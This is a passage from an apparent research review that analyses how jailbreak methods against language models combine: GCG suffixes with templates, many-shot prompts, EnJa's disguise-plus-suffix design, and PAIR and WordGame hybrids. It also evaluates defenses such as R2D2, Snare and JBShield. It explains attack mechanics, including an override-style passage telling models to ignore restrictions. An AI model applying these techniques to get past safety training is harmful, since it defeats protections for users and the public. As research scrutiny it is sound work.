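For the rule-based template, the independence benchmark is 1 − (1 − 0.08)(1 − 0.06), or about 13.5%. The observed 12% is slightly lower, so there is no sign that the template and suffix help each other. Using GCG's 0% on standard requests instead of 6% lowers the benchmark to 8%, slightly below the observed rate. The choice between the two GCG figures hardly matters, because 8% and 12% of 50 requests are four and six successes, and random variation could easily produce a gap of two.

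The in-context template gives a stronger hint of a combined effect. On its own, it failed on five of the 50 requests, and all five succeeded once Andriushchenko and colleagues added random search. A suffix that worked independently of the template on 6% of requests would be expected to succeed on fewer than one of those five. However, the search also gave the attack more attempts and more chances for a judging error. Even if the gain is real, the template alone accounts for 45 of the 50 successes.

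### Why one template failed and the other worked

Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the difference to prompt structure. R2D2's training prompts all had the same form, a request followed by a suffix, so the model may have learned to refuse that form. If so, a prompt with a different structure would avoid the refusal.

The HarmBench results for contextual requests support part of this explanation. R2D2 complied with 48% of these requests without a suffix, but with 21% when GCG had optimized a suffix for them. With suffixes optimized on other models, it complied with none. Zephyr complied with 86%, 90% and 82% in the same three conditions, so the suffixes do not simply make the requests unintelligible. R2D2 seems to have learned to refuse requests followed by an unreadable string, so adding a suffix can weaken an attack on a model trained this way.

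This doesn't explain why the rule-based template failed without a suffix. That template surrounds the request with a long list of rules and looks quite different from the training prompts, yet R2D2 refused 92% of the time. HarmBench's handwritten templates, collected from the internet, also failed on nearly all standard requests. R2D2 must have learned something broader than refusing one arrangement of text. The in-context template also kept working when random search put a suffix back after the request, but this is only a weak test because the search keeps only changes that make compliance more likely.

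A rival explanation is that R2D2 learned to avoid the agreeable openings that GCG targets. Its training made them less likely, and the rule-based template requires one. When Andriushchenko and colleagues changed templates, they also changed the search's target word from "Sure" to "Step". The new prompt may have worked because it led to an opening that R2D2 had not learned to avoid. However, another attack in HarmBench, Stochastic Few-Shot, uses a language model to write readable prompts and favors those that make a target opening more likely. It succeeded on 47% of standard requests to R2D2, so avoiding those openings is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

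Another possibility is that R2D2 recognizes harmful requests when they appear in their original wording. GCG and handwritten templates keep that wording, while PAIR and TAP can change it. This fits most of the table and would explain why the rule-based template failed. But the in-context template also inserts the request unchanged, and it succeeded 90% of the time.

The example in that template may have worked for a reason unrelated to suffixes. R2D2 had been a pure text predictor only 500 updates earlier, so an example of compliance might have influenced it more than it would a model with extensive refusal training. The template was less effective on Llama-2-Chat, which is consistent with this explanation, but the two models differ in many other ways.

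Researchers could test these explanations separately. They could keep the rule-based template and change only the requested opening, or keep the in-context template and add an unreadable string that no search had optimized. They could also replace the harmful example with a harmless one. Andriushchenko and colleagues wanted to find a successful attack and changed several things at once, so their result shows that R2D2 had a serious weakness but not what caused it.

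The training seems to have made R2D2 somewhat less useful. It scored 6.0 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 6.5 for Mistral's own chat model and 7.3 for Zephyr. Zephyr had an additional stage of training, so the defense does not explain the whole gap between it and R2D2. Training that repeatedly rewards the same refusal is also likely to make a model refuse more harmless requests, which MT-Bench does not measure.

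### Defenses that change the model's internal states

Developers could improve on R2D2's uneven results by training on more kinds of attack, as Mazeika and colleagues proposed, or by using a method that depends less on the wording of the prompt. Circuit breakers, one such method introduced in 2024, alter the model so that internal states associated with harmful output lead to nonsense, whatever prompt produced them.

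Latent adversarial training also works on the model's internal activations. The training program changes them slightly until the model tends to comply, then trains it to refuse despite the changes. The program doesn't search for a harmful string, so no suffix appears in the prompt and the model can't learn to associate refusal with one.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* compares latent adversarial training with a new defense on five open models. The new method finds a direction in the model's activations that refusal depends on, removes it, and trains the model to refuse without it. It then repeats the process with all the directions found so far removed. After up to ten rounds, the model should have several ways of refusing, so an attack that suppresses one would leave others working. The harmful training prompts contained no suffixes or jailbreak templates. The researchers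 did use readable jailbreaks, but not GCG, to choose which version of each model to keep.

| Defense | GCG | Handwritten templates | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, compared with Zephyr | 69.5% → 5.5% | 66.0% → 13.6% | 58.8% → 48.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 44.2% → 2.0% | 20.2% → 0.1% | 23.9% → 9.3% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 44.2% → 1.7% | 20.2% → 0.3% | 23.9% → 2.3% |

The last two rows are averages over the five models. They can be compared with each other but not with the R2D2 row, which comes from a different test. GCG and PAIR ran directly against each defended model, so the results can't be explained only by old prompts failing to transfer. Both defenses greatly reduced the success of suffixes and readable attacks, which R2D2 failed to do. One defense can therefore address both kinds of attack, but the two may still exploit different weaknesses, because a method that strengthens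 refusal generally could protect against both.

Fail-closed alignment still has gaps. On Gemma2-9B, an attack that reverses the order of the words and asks the model to restore it succeeded 21.5% of the time. On Llama3-8B, prefilling the start of an agreeable reply succeeded on at least 83.5% of requests. This matters for hybrid attacks because the defense appears to protect Llama3-8B mainly by making an agreeable opening hard to produce. If a template helped the suffix search produce that opening, the model might well continue from it. This remains untested, since none of the attacks in the main comparison combined a readable template with an unreadable suffix.

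Both defenses made models more likely to refuse harmless requests. XSTest contains safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. The five models answered an average of 92% of these questions with no defense, 80% with fail-closed alignment, and 61% with latent adversarial training. The paper's overall compliance rate for fail-closed alignment, 88.5%, is higher because it averages XSTest with ordinary instructions, which the models almost always answered. The training data included 200 other XSTest questions, so the drop might be larger on unfamiliar questions of this type. General ability changed little. The average MT-Bench score was 6.6 with no defense, 6.3 with fail-closed alignment, and 5.9 with latent adversarial training.

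### Snare

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, try to steer the suffix search itself toward suffixes that fail. They chose 100 "trap" tokens that rarely appear in ordinary text, then fine-tuned a small set of added weights so that a suffix containing a trap token scores better in the search than a similar suffix without one. Further training keeps the harmful opening unlikely even with the trap token present. It also favors a harmless reply that isn't a refusal, which can end an attack early if the attack program stops as soon as the model no longer refuses. If a suffix does succeed, any trap tokens in it mark the prompt as suspicious.

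Across three models and five attacks, the average success rate fell from 53% to 1%. That 1% excludes successful jailbreaks that contained a trap token. Including them raises the average to 8.3%, and the rate for one attack designed to transfer between models to 30%. The 1% figure is appropriate only if the operator blocks prompts that contain trap tokens, because otherwise the attacker still receives the harmful answer.

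With all jailbreaks counted, GCG's success rate fell from 35% to 3%. Snare also helped against readable attacks, although it was designed to stop suffixes. Success rates fell from 38% to 4% for handwritten templates and from 17% to 6% for PAIR. Its protection against readable attacks varies between models, though. On Qwen-2.5-7B, PAIR's success rate fell only from 14% to 10%, and an attack that breaks up and rephrases the request still succeeded 21% of the time.

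AutoDAN's success rate fell to almost zero, partly because AutoDAN counts any reply without a refusal as a success and stops searching. At least 96% of the replies it counted as successes against Snare were harmless. An attacker who checked the content could reject those replies and continue the search.

Snare may be the only one of these later defenses tested on a true hybrid. The five attacks used to test it include the method of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which succeeded on 77% to 94% of requests to the undefended models. Du and colleagues describe this method as a suffix attack and do not say whether they kept the template. They probably did, because they allowed only five optimization steps, too few for a search from scratch to reach such rates. A perplexity filter blocked most GCG prompts but did not reduce this method's success, as would be expected if readable text surrounded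 the suffix.

Against Snare, this attack succeeded on 5% of requests, including those with trap tokens. If handwritten templates succeed 4% of the time and GCG 3%, a combined attack would succeed 6.9% of the time, assuming the two work independently. The result therefore gives no sign that the two parts reinforce each other, but the 4% figure comes from different templates. A modest interaction would also be hard to detect at such low rates.

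Du and colleagues tested Snare against attackers who knew about the defense. Even when GCG avoided every trap token and ran for up to 4,000 steps, it never succeeded on Qwen-2.5-7B. These attackers changed only how they searched for a suffix, whereas the attack that succeeded against R2D2 changed the readable part of the prompt. An equivalent test of Snare would involve writing a new template for the defended model before starting the search.

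The effect on usefulness was generally small but varied by model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, scores fell by 0.7 points on LLaMA-3-8B, 1.5 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 4.2 on Vicuna-13B. Du and colleagues did not measure refusals of harmless requests, but they checked how often harmless text contained enough trap tokens to be flagged. The average was 0.2% for Qwen and LLaMA and about 5% for Vicuna, so blocking every flagged prompt would reject roughly one harmless input in 20 on Vicuna.

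## Two other combinations from 2024: many-shot prompts and disguised requests

The template that worked best against R2D2 was built on one example of compliance. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, filled prompts with as many as hundreds of such examples and tested whether adding a GCG suffix made the prompts more effective. *EnJa* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which a language model disguises each request before the search for a suffix begins. Both studies include results for a suffix without the readable text, which Andriushchenko and colleagues did not test.

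### How many-shot jailbreaking works

To build a many-shot prompt, the attacker prepares a long fake conversation in which an assistant answers a user's harmful questions. The attacker then adds the real request at the end and sends everything to the model as a single prompt. With enough examples, the model can follow the pattern of compliance despite its refusal training. The attack became practical in 2023, when context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) grew from the length of a long essay to that of several novels.

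Anil and colleagues had a model without safety training write the examples, although a person could also write them. An attacker can reuse the same examples for many requests. Examples on a variety of topics worked on requests about deception even when none of them involved deception, but examples about discrimination alone did not.

The table shows how often Claude 2.0, a 2023 model, gave harmful responses to four kinds of request. Another copy of Claude 2.0 judged the responses, and its judgments matched human labels on about 98% of 2,000 test responses.

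| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

Success rates reveal little about short prompts, because nearly every attempt fails. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured how probable a given harmful answer was. Its average negative log-probability, or loss, falls with the number of examples n according to a power law:

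loss(n) = C n^(−α) + K.

C sets the height of the curve, α determines how quickly more examples bring the loss down, and K is the level at which the loss flattens out. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same kind of curve for Llama 3.1 8B. Anil and colleagues also found it on harmless tasks such as trivia questions. This suggests that the attack relies on a model's ordinary ability to learn from examples in its prompt, an ability that can't be removed without making the model less useful.

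The formula also gives a way to measure what a second attack adds. If K is zero, reaching a loss of L takes (C/L)^(1/α) examples, so lowering C reduces the number needed. With α at 0.5, lowering C by 20% reduces it by 36%. In the tests by Anil and colleagues, refusal training raised C but left α largely unchanged, even when the training data included many-shot prompts. A longer prompt could overcome this training, and so could a combination that brought C back down.

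According to *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), the model's internal representation of the final request moves away from the region associated with refusal as the number of examples grows. The paper proposes counteracting this by adding one fixed example of safe behavior at the end of the prompt. Anil and colleagues had tried putting 20 refusals at the start, which lowered the success rate of a 205-example prompt only from 61% to 54%. A written warning placed both before and after the examples lowered it to 2%. This may be because text near the end of a long prompt has more influence, but the warning also differed from the refusals in content.

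### Adding a suffix or a readable framing

Anil and colleagues found a GCG suffix using requests without examples, then attached it to every question in the fake conversation, including the real request at the end. The suffix made the harmful response far more probable when the prompt had no examples, but it had a much smaller effect when there were many.

They also tried a readable framing based on Wei and colleagues' competing-objectives attacks. It prescribed an agreeable opening for each answer, including the one the model still had to write. This framing raised the probability of a harmful response at every prompt length they tested. *PANDAS*, a later attack, likewise adds phrases to the fake conversation, and it also optimizes the choice of examples.

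Anil and colleagues speculate that the suffix's effect depended on its position in the prompt. The search had found the suffix for a short prompt, and each added example pushed it further from the start. A readable instruction has the same meaning wherever it appears, so it might be less affected by the move. There are at least two other possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that the examples had already brought the loss too close to zero for the suffix to lower it much further. Suppose the loss is 60 for a plain request, 20 with only the suffix and 15 with only 30 examples. The suffix lowers the loss by 40 for the plain request, but it can't take another 40 off 15, because a loss can't be negative. This is another form of the ceiling effect. It could also explain why the framing kept its effect, since the losses in that test were around 500, far from zero, while those in the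 suffix test were mostly between about 10 and 100.

The suffix and the examples may also have had the same effect. The requests and answers in the suffix test came from AdvBench, which pairs each request with the kind of short, agreeable opening that GCG targets. Each example therefore showed the model an opening similar to the one the suffix was meant to produce. After dozens of these examples, the suffix may have had little further effect. The framing also prescribes an opening, but its test used different requests and scored much longer answers, so the two results are hard to compare.

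To check the position explanation, Anil and colleagues ran the search again with ten examples already in the prompt. The resulting suffix's effectiveness did not depend strongly on the number of examples, up to about 30. A suffix found in a many-shot prompt can apparently still work when the prompt's length changes. However, they also attached the suffix only to the final request. In the original test, the suffix followed every question, and the model may have come to treat the unreadable string as ordinary formatting.

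Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, tested position more directly by moving optimized tokens from one end of a request to the other. They used 100 AdvBench requests and five open models. On Llama 2 (7B), suffixes succeeded on 40% of requests when placed at the end, and on only 41% when the researchers also tried them at the front. Vicuna was more sensitive to position. Tokens optimized for the front succeeded on 83% of requests when placed there, and on 99% when the researchers also tried them at the end.

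The largest change came when Eddoubi and colleagues used suffixes optimized on Llama 2 to attack Vicuna. The suffixes succeeded on 24% of requests when placed at the end, and on 73% when success in either position counted. So for about half the requests, the tokens worked only in a position they had not been optimized for. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that moving a suffix generally makes it ineffective. But trying both positions gives the attack a second chance, and Vicuna has weak refusal training. Without a success rate for plain requests, it is unclear how much the tokens contributed.

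The text around a suffix also changes when the request changes. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* reports results for more than 1,000 suffixes, each optimized for one request on Gemma 2. Most worked on over 2% of the harmful requests tested, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. Suffixes therefore vary greatly in how well they work with new text, and the single suffix in the main many-shot test could have been unusually fragile.

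The suffix experiment still comes closer to a four-cell comparison than anything in the original study by Andriushchenko and colleagues. It tests the same requests alone, with examples, with the suffix and with both, using the same measure throughout. Anil and colleagues also included a random suffix as a control, though they do not discuss its result. The main limitation is that they measured the probability of a set response, which can change a great deal without affecting how often the model complies.

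A separate group within the team measured success rates on HarmBench's 200 standard requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded on 31% of requests to Claude 2.0. PAIR, the most successful earlier attack in the comparison, succeeded on 2%. The rate rose to about 40% when the group rephrased the questions using prompts from other HarmBench attacks, including gradient-based ones. If those prompts and the many-shot attack succeeded independently, the prompts would need a 13% success rate on their own to explain the rise. That seems high for Claude 2.0, but the team did not report the prompts' separate rate. Rephrasing the questions also made the examples more varied, which could itself have raised the success rate.

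### Many-shot prompts with random variations

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports a clearer benefit from combining many-shot prompts with a different attack, which randomly scrambles letters and changes capitalization, resending the prompt until a version succeeds. On 159 HarmBench requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain requests succeeded 0.6% of the time, a 100-example prompt 6.3%, random variations 74.2%, and the combination 89.2%. If the two attacks worked independently, the combination would succeed about 76% of the time. However, the number of tries differed. The random variations had up to 6,000 tries per request, with or without the examples, while the 6.3% appears to come from a single try. The examples alone might have done much better with as many attempts. Even so, adding them to the random variations matched in 218 tries the success rate that the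 variations alone reached in 6,000. The GCG result may have been different because Anil and colleagues added a suffix found without the examples, whereas Hughes and colleagues varied the examples and the request together and stopped when the whole prompt worked.

### EnJa's three parts

Zhang and colleagues designed EnJa as a combination from the start. It has two readable parts and a suffix:

- **Disguise.** Vicuna-13B rewrites the harmful request as a scenario that hides its purpose. The same model answers the new version, then checks that it still asks for the same information as the original. If it doesn't, the model writes another.
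- **Connecting passage.** A handwritten text tells the target model to ignore its restrictions, stay on topic and leave out warnings. It also prescribes an opening that includes the first words of Vicuna's answer.
- **Suffix.** A modified version of GCG searches for tokens that make the target begin with those same words from Vicuna's answer.

The connecting passage has a similar function to the rule-based template of Andriushchenko and colleagues. The passage contains a request for a particular opening, and the search is designed to optimize for that same opening.

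Zhang and colleagues changed GCG in three ways. They had noticed that a model sometimes begins to comply and then refuses partway through, so they added a penalty on the probability of refusal words later in the reply. Their version also optimizes several suffixes at once and concentrates on those that improve fastest. Finally, it starts from a suffix already found for one request on Llama 2. This sped up the search for other requests, much like the self-transfer described earlier.

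### Success rates and missing conditions

The main tests used the same 50 AdvBench requests that Andriushchenko and colleagues used. Zhang and colleagues ran GCG themselves but took the figures for PAIR and for GPTFuzzer, a program that modifies handwritten templates, from another team's evaluation.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | GPTFuzzer | EnJa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 86% | 97% | 93% | 98% |
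| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 95% | 94% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B | 64% | 27% | 31% | 94% |
| Llama-2-13B | 38% | 13% | 41% | 88% |

On the Vicuna models, a combination has almost no room to improve on its parts. On the Llama models, EnJa did much better than any of the other attacks. If the successes of GCG and GPTFuzzer were independent, trying both would succeed 75% of the time on the smaller Llama model and 63% on the larger one, well below EnJa's 94% and 88%.

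However, these are stand-ins for EnJa's parts. Zhang and colleagues did not test the disguise and connecting passage without a suffix. For independence to explain the results, that readable text alone would have to succeed on about 83% of requests to the smaller Llama model and 81% to the larger one. Such rates would be surprising, since the rule-based template of Andriushchenko and colleagues scored 0% on both. But EnJa's text also hides the request and supplies the start of an answer, which could make it considerably stronger. The GCG column is not a true suffix-only result for EnJa either, because GCG lacks EnJa's three changes to the search.

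The choice of judge may also favor EnJa. A response counted as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals and a trained classifier rated it harmful. Neither step checks whether the response answers the original request, a weakness that Zhang and colleagues point out in earlier uses of the classifier. Their own topic check covers only the disguised prompt. A model that received a crime story could continue it in a way the classifier rated harmful without giving the information the attacker wanted. This error is less likely with ordinary GCG, which leaves the request unchanged.

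### Removing one part at a time

Zhang and colleagues removed components of EnJa one at a time and reran the attack on Llama-2-7B. Every removal lowered the success rate and lengthened the search. Removing the connecting passage lowered the success rate most, from 94% to 44%. Removing the words from Vicuna's answer also weakened the attack substantially. Among the changes to GCG, optimizing several suffixes at once raised the success rate most, and the penalty on refusal words sped up the search most.

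Disguised requests with the improved search succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 64% for ordinary GCG on undisguised requests. With 50 requests, the gap is only ten successes, so part of it could be chance, and the two searches may have had different budgets. EnJa's search may also have had a harder target, because it looks for a suffix that makes the model begin with specific words from another model's answer. Without the connecting passage, the prompt has no instruction to use those words, so the suffix alone has to produce them.

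If that is the reason, the passage and the suffix strongly reinforce each other. If they worked independently, the passage would have to succeed on 89% of the disguised requests without a suffix to explain the rise from 44% to 94%. But the design may partly cause this interaction, because the suffix is optimized to produce an opening chosen to match the passage. A suffix optimized for an ordinary agreeable opening might have lost less of its effectiveness when the passage was removed.

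The ablations never remove the disguise or the suffix. They show that the connecting passage matters when both are present, but not whether a disguised request needs an optimized suffix. Two more runs on the same requests would have helped, one with all the readable text and no suffix, and one with the modified GCG on plain requests. Together with the full attack and a no-attack baseline, they would have covered all four combinations of including or omitting the disguise and the suffix.

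### Reusing the suffixes on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Zhang and colleagues could not run GCG on OpenAI's closed models, so they took one or two suffixes found on Llama-2-7B and combined each with several disguised versions of every request. They counted an attack as successful if any combination worked.

| Disguised versions | Suffixes | Total tries | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 88% | 34% |
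| 5 | 2 | 10 | 96% | 36% |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 96% | 44% |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 96% | 56% |

Starting from five disguises and one suffix, adding a second suffix raised the rate on GPT-4 by two points, to 36%, while adding five more disguises raised it by ten, to 44%. Both options used ten tries. The wording of the disguise may therefore have mattered more than the choice of suffix, as in the transfer tests by Chu and colleagues, where the readable text seemed to account for most of the effect. The evidence is thin, though, because the difference between 36% and 44% is only four requests, and with ten disguises the second suffix added 12 points.

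Zhang and colleagues concluded that token-level attacks can work on closed models if a template hides the attacker's intent. Their results show that the whole prompt transfers to closed models, but not that the suffix contributes anything there. The template alone might have succeeded just as often, especially with up to 20 tries per request.

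## GCG combined with PAIR and with WordGame (2025)

*Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (Ahmed, Kandula and colleagues, 2025) tests adding GCG to two existing attacks, PAIR and WordGame. The two parts of the combined prompt seem to be meant to elicit different opening words, whereas EnJa's suffix and connecting passage are meant to elicit the same ones. Adding GCG to PAIR sharply raised the success rate on two models but, by one judge's count, lowered it on a third. Adding GCG to WordGame barely changed the success rate.

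PAIR and WordGame both use readable text, but language models write much of it. In PAIR, people write only the instructions for the attacking model. In WordGame, people write the rules of a puzzle, and a model fills in the rest for each request. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about handwritten templates.

### How PAIR and WordGame work

PAIR, one of the attacks that still worked on R2D2, uses a second language model, the attacker, to revise a prompt based on the target's replies. Chao, Robey and colleagues designed it to need neither human effort nor access to the target's weights, and described it in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). A judge checks each reply, and the search ends when the judge classifies one as a jailbreak. The attacker keeps the whole history, but each prompt starts a new conversation with the target.

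The attacker model's instructions suggest role-play, logical argument or an appeal to authority. PAIR succeeded on 88 of 100 requests against Vicuna-13B, while GCG alone succeeded on 56. Role-play worked best, and was enough to find 82 of PAIR's 88 jailbreaks. Against Llama-2-7B, PAIR succeeded on 4% of requests and GCG on 2%. Chao and colleagues ran 30 separate conversations per request with only three tries in each, because most successes came on the first or second try.

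*WordGame* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) hides the most incriminating word in a request. A model replaces the word with a placeholder and writes hints from which the target can work it out. The prompt then lacks the word that refusal training most strongly associates with refusing. The target also has to discuss the hints before it answers, so its reply would not naturally begin with a refusal or an answer. The attack is meant to exploit what Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization, since few refusal examples look like a word puzzle.

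A stronger version adds unrelated questions for the target to answer before the puzzle. In a test on about 50 requests, the puzzle alone succeeded 62% of the time on Llama 2. Asking for an explanation of each hint raised this to 74%, and the unrelated questions raised it to 86%. On Claude 3 the three rates were 38%, 46% and 76%.

### How the suffix was added

In the PAIR hybrid, the program attaches a GCG string to every prompt the attacker model writes. To save time, Ahmed and colleagues optimized a single token instead of a full suffix. They cite a finding that longer suffixes work better up to a point, which seems to be a reason to use more than one token. Their published algorithm also chooses the token before the attacker model writes the accompanying prompt. Andriushchenko and colleagues, by contrast, searched for suffixes with the template already in place, so they could fit them to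 the surrounding text.

In the WordGame hybrid, the search does run on the finished puzzle prompt, but Ahmed and colleagues first removed the unrelated questions. GCG needs the reply to begin with its target opening, and the model would have answered those questions first. Removing them may have weakened the readable part of the prompt. In the original Llama 2 test, the questions had raised the success rate by 12 percentage points, or about six requests.

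### Results under two judges

The targets were Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Ahmed and colleagues describe their test set as 850 requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of refusal behavior, but the number matches a collection that Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made in *JBShield* by merging 520 requests from AdvBench with 330 from HEx-PHI. The PAIR prompts in the baseline came from the *JBShield* team, so the requests probably did too.

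| Judge | Attack | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | PAIR | 44.0% | 9.4% | 23.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | GCG + PAIR | 78.0% | 24.0% | 79.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | WordGame | 66.0% | 37.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama Guard 2 | GCG + WordGame | 65.7% | 37.4% | 39.1% |
| SORRY-Bench judge | PAIR | 75.8% | 31.4% | 58.4% |
| SORRY-Bench judge | GCG + PAIR | 87.4% | 24.2% | 91.6% |
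| SORRY-Bench judge | WordGame | 83.2% | 56.6% | 82.0% |
| SORRY-Bench judge | GCG + WordGame | 84.0% | 56.8% | 80.4% |

Ahmed and colleagues call the SORRY-Bench judge, a fine-tuned Mistral model, the stricter of the two, meaning that it catches more harmful replies and so usually gives the attacks higher success rates. They noticed that Llama Guard missed many jailbreaks. In an earlier comparison with human labels on 100 responses, Chao and colleagues found that the original Llama Guard missed 47% of the jailbreaks. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) also found general-purpose safety classifiers unsuitable for judging its requests, while most of the models fine-tuned for the purpose matched human judgments more than 80% of the time.

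The PAIR hybrid also used Llama Guard to decide when each search could stop, which raises the same problem as the GPT-4 judge of Andriushchenko and colleagues, so the SORRY-Bench judge's figures are fairer. By those figures, adding GCG to PAIR raised the success rate by 33 points on Llama-3 and 12 on Vicuna, but lowered it by 7 on Llama-2. Each rate is based on several hundred requests, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

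Even the SORRY-Bench judge is least reliable on Llama-3, where the gain is largest. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues checked both types of judge against human labels using F1, which penalizes missed and falsely counted jailbreaks and equals 1 for a perfect judge. On replies to PAIR prompts, the SORRY-Bench judge scored 0.89 for Vicuna-7B and Llama-2 but only 0.67 for Llama-3. Llama Guard's scores were almost identical.

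### When the suffix and the framing want different openings

Adding GCG to WordGame changed the success rate by at most 1.6 percentage points in any of the six comparisons. On Llama-2, more than 40% of requests still failed, so a ceiling effect can't explain the result there. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the result to a conflict between the suffix, which is optimized to make the reply open with agreement, and the puzzle, which leads the model to open by discussing hints. They had told the target models to solve the puzzle silently, but the models nearly always reasoned about it in the reply.

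This conflict could make the suffix useless or counterproductive. If the puzzle influences the model more, the agreeable opening remains unlikely whatever tokens the search tries. If the suffix has more influence, the model may skip the puzzle and start with a direct answer. The exchange would then look more like the examples in the model's refusal training, a resemblance WordGame was designed to avoid, and the success rate could fall below that of the puzzle alone.

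Ahmed and colleagues report that adding GCG made WordGame slightly worse on Llama-2, but the change was a loss of 0.4 points under one judge and a gain of 0.2 under the other. These numbers fit a suffix that was too weak to have any effect better than one that hurt the attack. A weak suffix is a real possibility if they used the one-token search here as well.

Researchers could separate these explanations by measuring the probability of the target opening before and after the search. They could also replace that opening with the first words of a puzzle solution and see whether the suffix begins to help. In EnJa and the hybrid of Andriushchenko and colleagues, the readable prompt includes an instruction to start with the same opening that the search optimizes for. The success of those hybrids may depend on this match. If so, their results are weak evidence of what a suffix would add to a prompt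 that makes the reply start differently.

### How much of the PAIR gain comes from GCG

Ahmed and colleagues state in their abstract that combining GCG with PAIR worked consistently better than either method alone. Their results don't support this, because they did not report results for GCG alone, and the hybrid did worse than PAIR on Llama-2 under the SORRY-Bench judge.

GCG alone would need to succeed on 48% of requests to Vicuna-7B and 80% to Llama-3 to explain the results under the independence benchmark. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues ran ordinary GCG on the same undefended models with the same type of judge, and it succeeded on 86% of requests to Vicuna-7B and 64% to Llama-3. On Vicuna, the hybrid is therefore no better than running the two attacks separately. On Llama-3 it is somewhat better, at 91.6% against an expected 85%, but the GCG rate for Llama-3 comes from only about 50 prompts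 and could easily be off by 13 points.

The hybrid does worse in the same comparison on Llama-2, where GCG alone succeeded on 50% of requests, about twice the hybrid's rate. But GCG alone used a full suffix, and a single token would probably have succeeded less often on any of these models. If so, the Llama-3 result would look more like a real interaction between the two methods, and the Llama-2 result less like interference between them.

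A larger problem is that the PAIR baseline apparently had only one prompt for each request. Ahmed and colleagues took these prompts from Zhang, Zhai and colleagues instead of running PAIR themselves. The hybrid ran a new search against each target, with five conversations of up to ten tries each. If each new PAIR prompt had an independent 58.4% chance of succeeding on Llama-3, at least one of three tries would succeed 93% of the time, slightly more often than the hybrid, without any suffix. Real tries are not independent, since some requests fail with every prompt, but 50 tries could still raise PAIR's success rate a lot.

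When Zhang, Zhai and colleagues generated a fresh set of 50 PAIR prompts for Vicuna-7B, 88% succeeded, about the same as the hybrid's 87.4%. On Llama-3, a fresh set succeeded only 30% of the time, far below the baseline figure of 58.4%. PAIR's success rate varies so much between runs that a single borrowed figure is a poor basis for comparison.

The hybrid also differed from standard PAIR in ways unrelated to GCG. Ahmed and colleagues rewrote the attacker model's instructions to put more emphasis on emotional scenarios and indirect language. They also changed the refinement step so that it inserted new tokens into a prompt instead of replacing the whole prompt. Their attacker was Vicuna-7B, a small model, which may have weakened the hybrid. In tests by Chao and colleagues, replacing the larger Mixtral with Vicuna-13B as the attacker lowered PAIR's success rate from 88% to 78%.

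Any of these changes could have contributed to the gains on Vicuna and Llama-3 or to the loss on Llama-2. The experiments lack a control that runs the modified PAIR with the same attacker and number of tries but without the GCG token. A useful second control would put a random token in the same position.

### JBShield and Gradient Cuff

Ahmed and colleagues also tested the attacks against two defenses that examine a prompt while the model is running, but left perplexity filters for later work.

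JBShield looks for two patterns in a model's activations. One distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the other distinguishes jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues represent each pattern as a direction, v_harm or v_jail, which they calculate from the differences between 30 prompts of each kind. If a new prompt matches both directions closely enough, the program edits the activations h at two chosen layers:

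h → h + δ₁ v_harm and h → h − δ₂ v_jail.

Each δ is the average difference between the two kinds of prompt along that direction. The edit makes the model register the request more strongly as harmful and weakens whatever made the jailbreak work. Across nine attacks and five models, it lowered the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

Gradient Cuff relies on how often, and how consistently, the model refuses. Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, define the refusal loss of a prompt x as

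φ(x) = 1 − P(the model refuses x).

The program estimates this loss from ten sampled replies and rejects the prompt if it is below 0.5, meaning that most of the replies were refusals. Otherwise, it adds small random changes to the numerical representation of the prompt and measures how steeply φ changes. The change tends to be steeper for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, so the program rejects prompts whose steepness exceeds a threshold. Hu and colleagues set this threshold so that the program would refuse about 5% of harmless requests. Gradient Cuff leaves the model's weights unchanged, although Ahmed and colleagues describe it as a defense applied during training.

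Their abstract states that the hybrids "reliably pierced advanced defenses" that had fully blocked each readable attack alone. The detailed results are much narrower. On Llama-2 and Llama-3, both defenses stopped every attack. The hybrids got through only on Vicuna-7B, and only in three of four cases:

| Attack on Vicuna-7B | JBShield | Gradient Cuff |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.04% (probably 4%) | 0% |
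| GCG + PAIR | 37% | 58% |
| WordGame | 0% | 0% |
| GCG + WordGame | 0% | 57% |

The first figure is almost certainly a copying error. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues list PAIR's success rate against JBShield as the fraction 0.04, or 4%. A rate of 0.04% would mean about a third of one success in 850 requests. They also tested GCG alone, which succeeded 18% of the time. If the two attacks worked independently, combining them would succeed 21% of the time, so the hybrid's 37% suggests some interaction. However, the GCG figure again comes from about 50 prompts, and the hybrid's search differed from those used in GCG and PAIR.

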